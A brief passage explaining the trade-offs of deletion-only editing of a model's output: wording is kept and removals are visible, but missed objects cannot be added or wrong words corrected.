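Editing keeps the model's wording for everything it doesn't delete, and a user can see what it removed. But it can't add an object the model overlooked or replace a wrong word with the right one.
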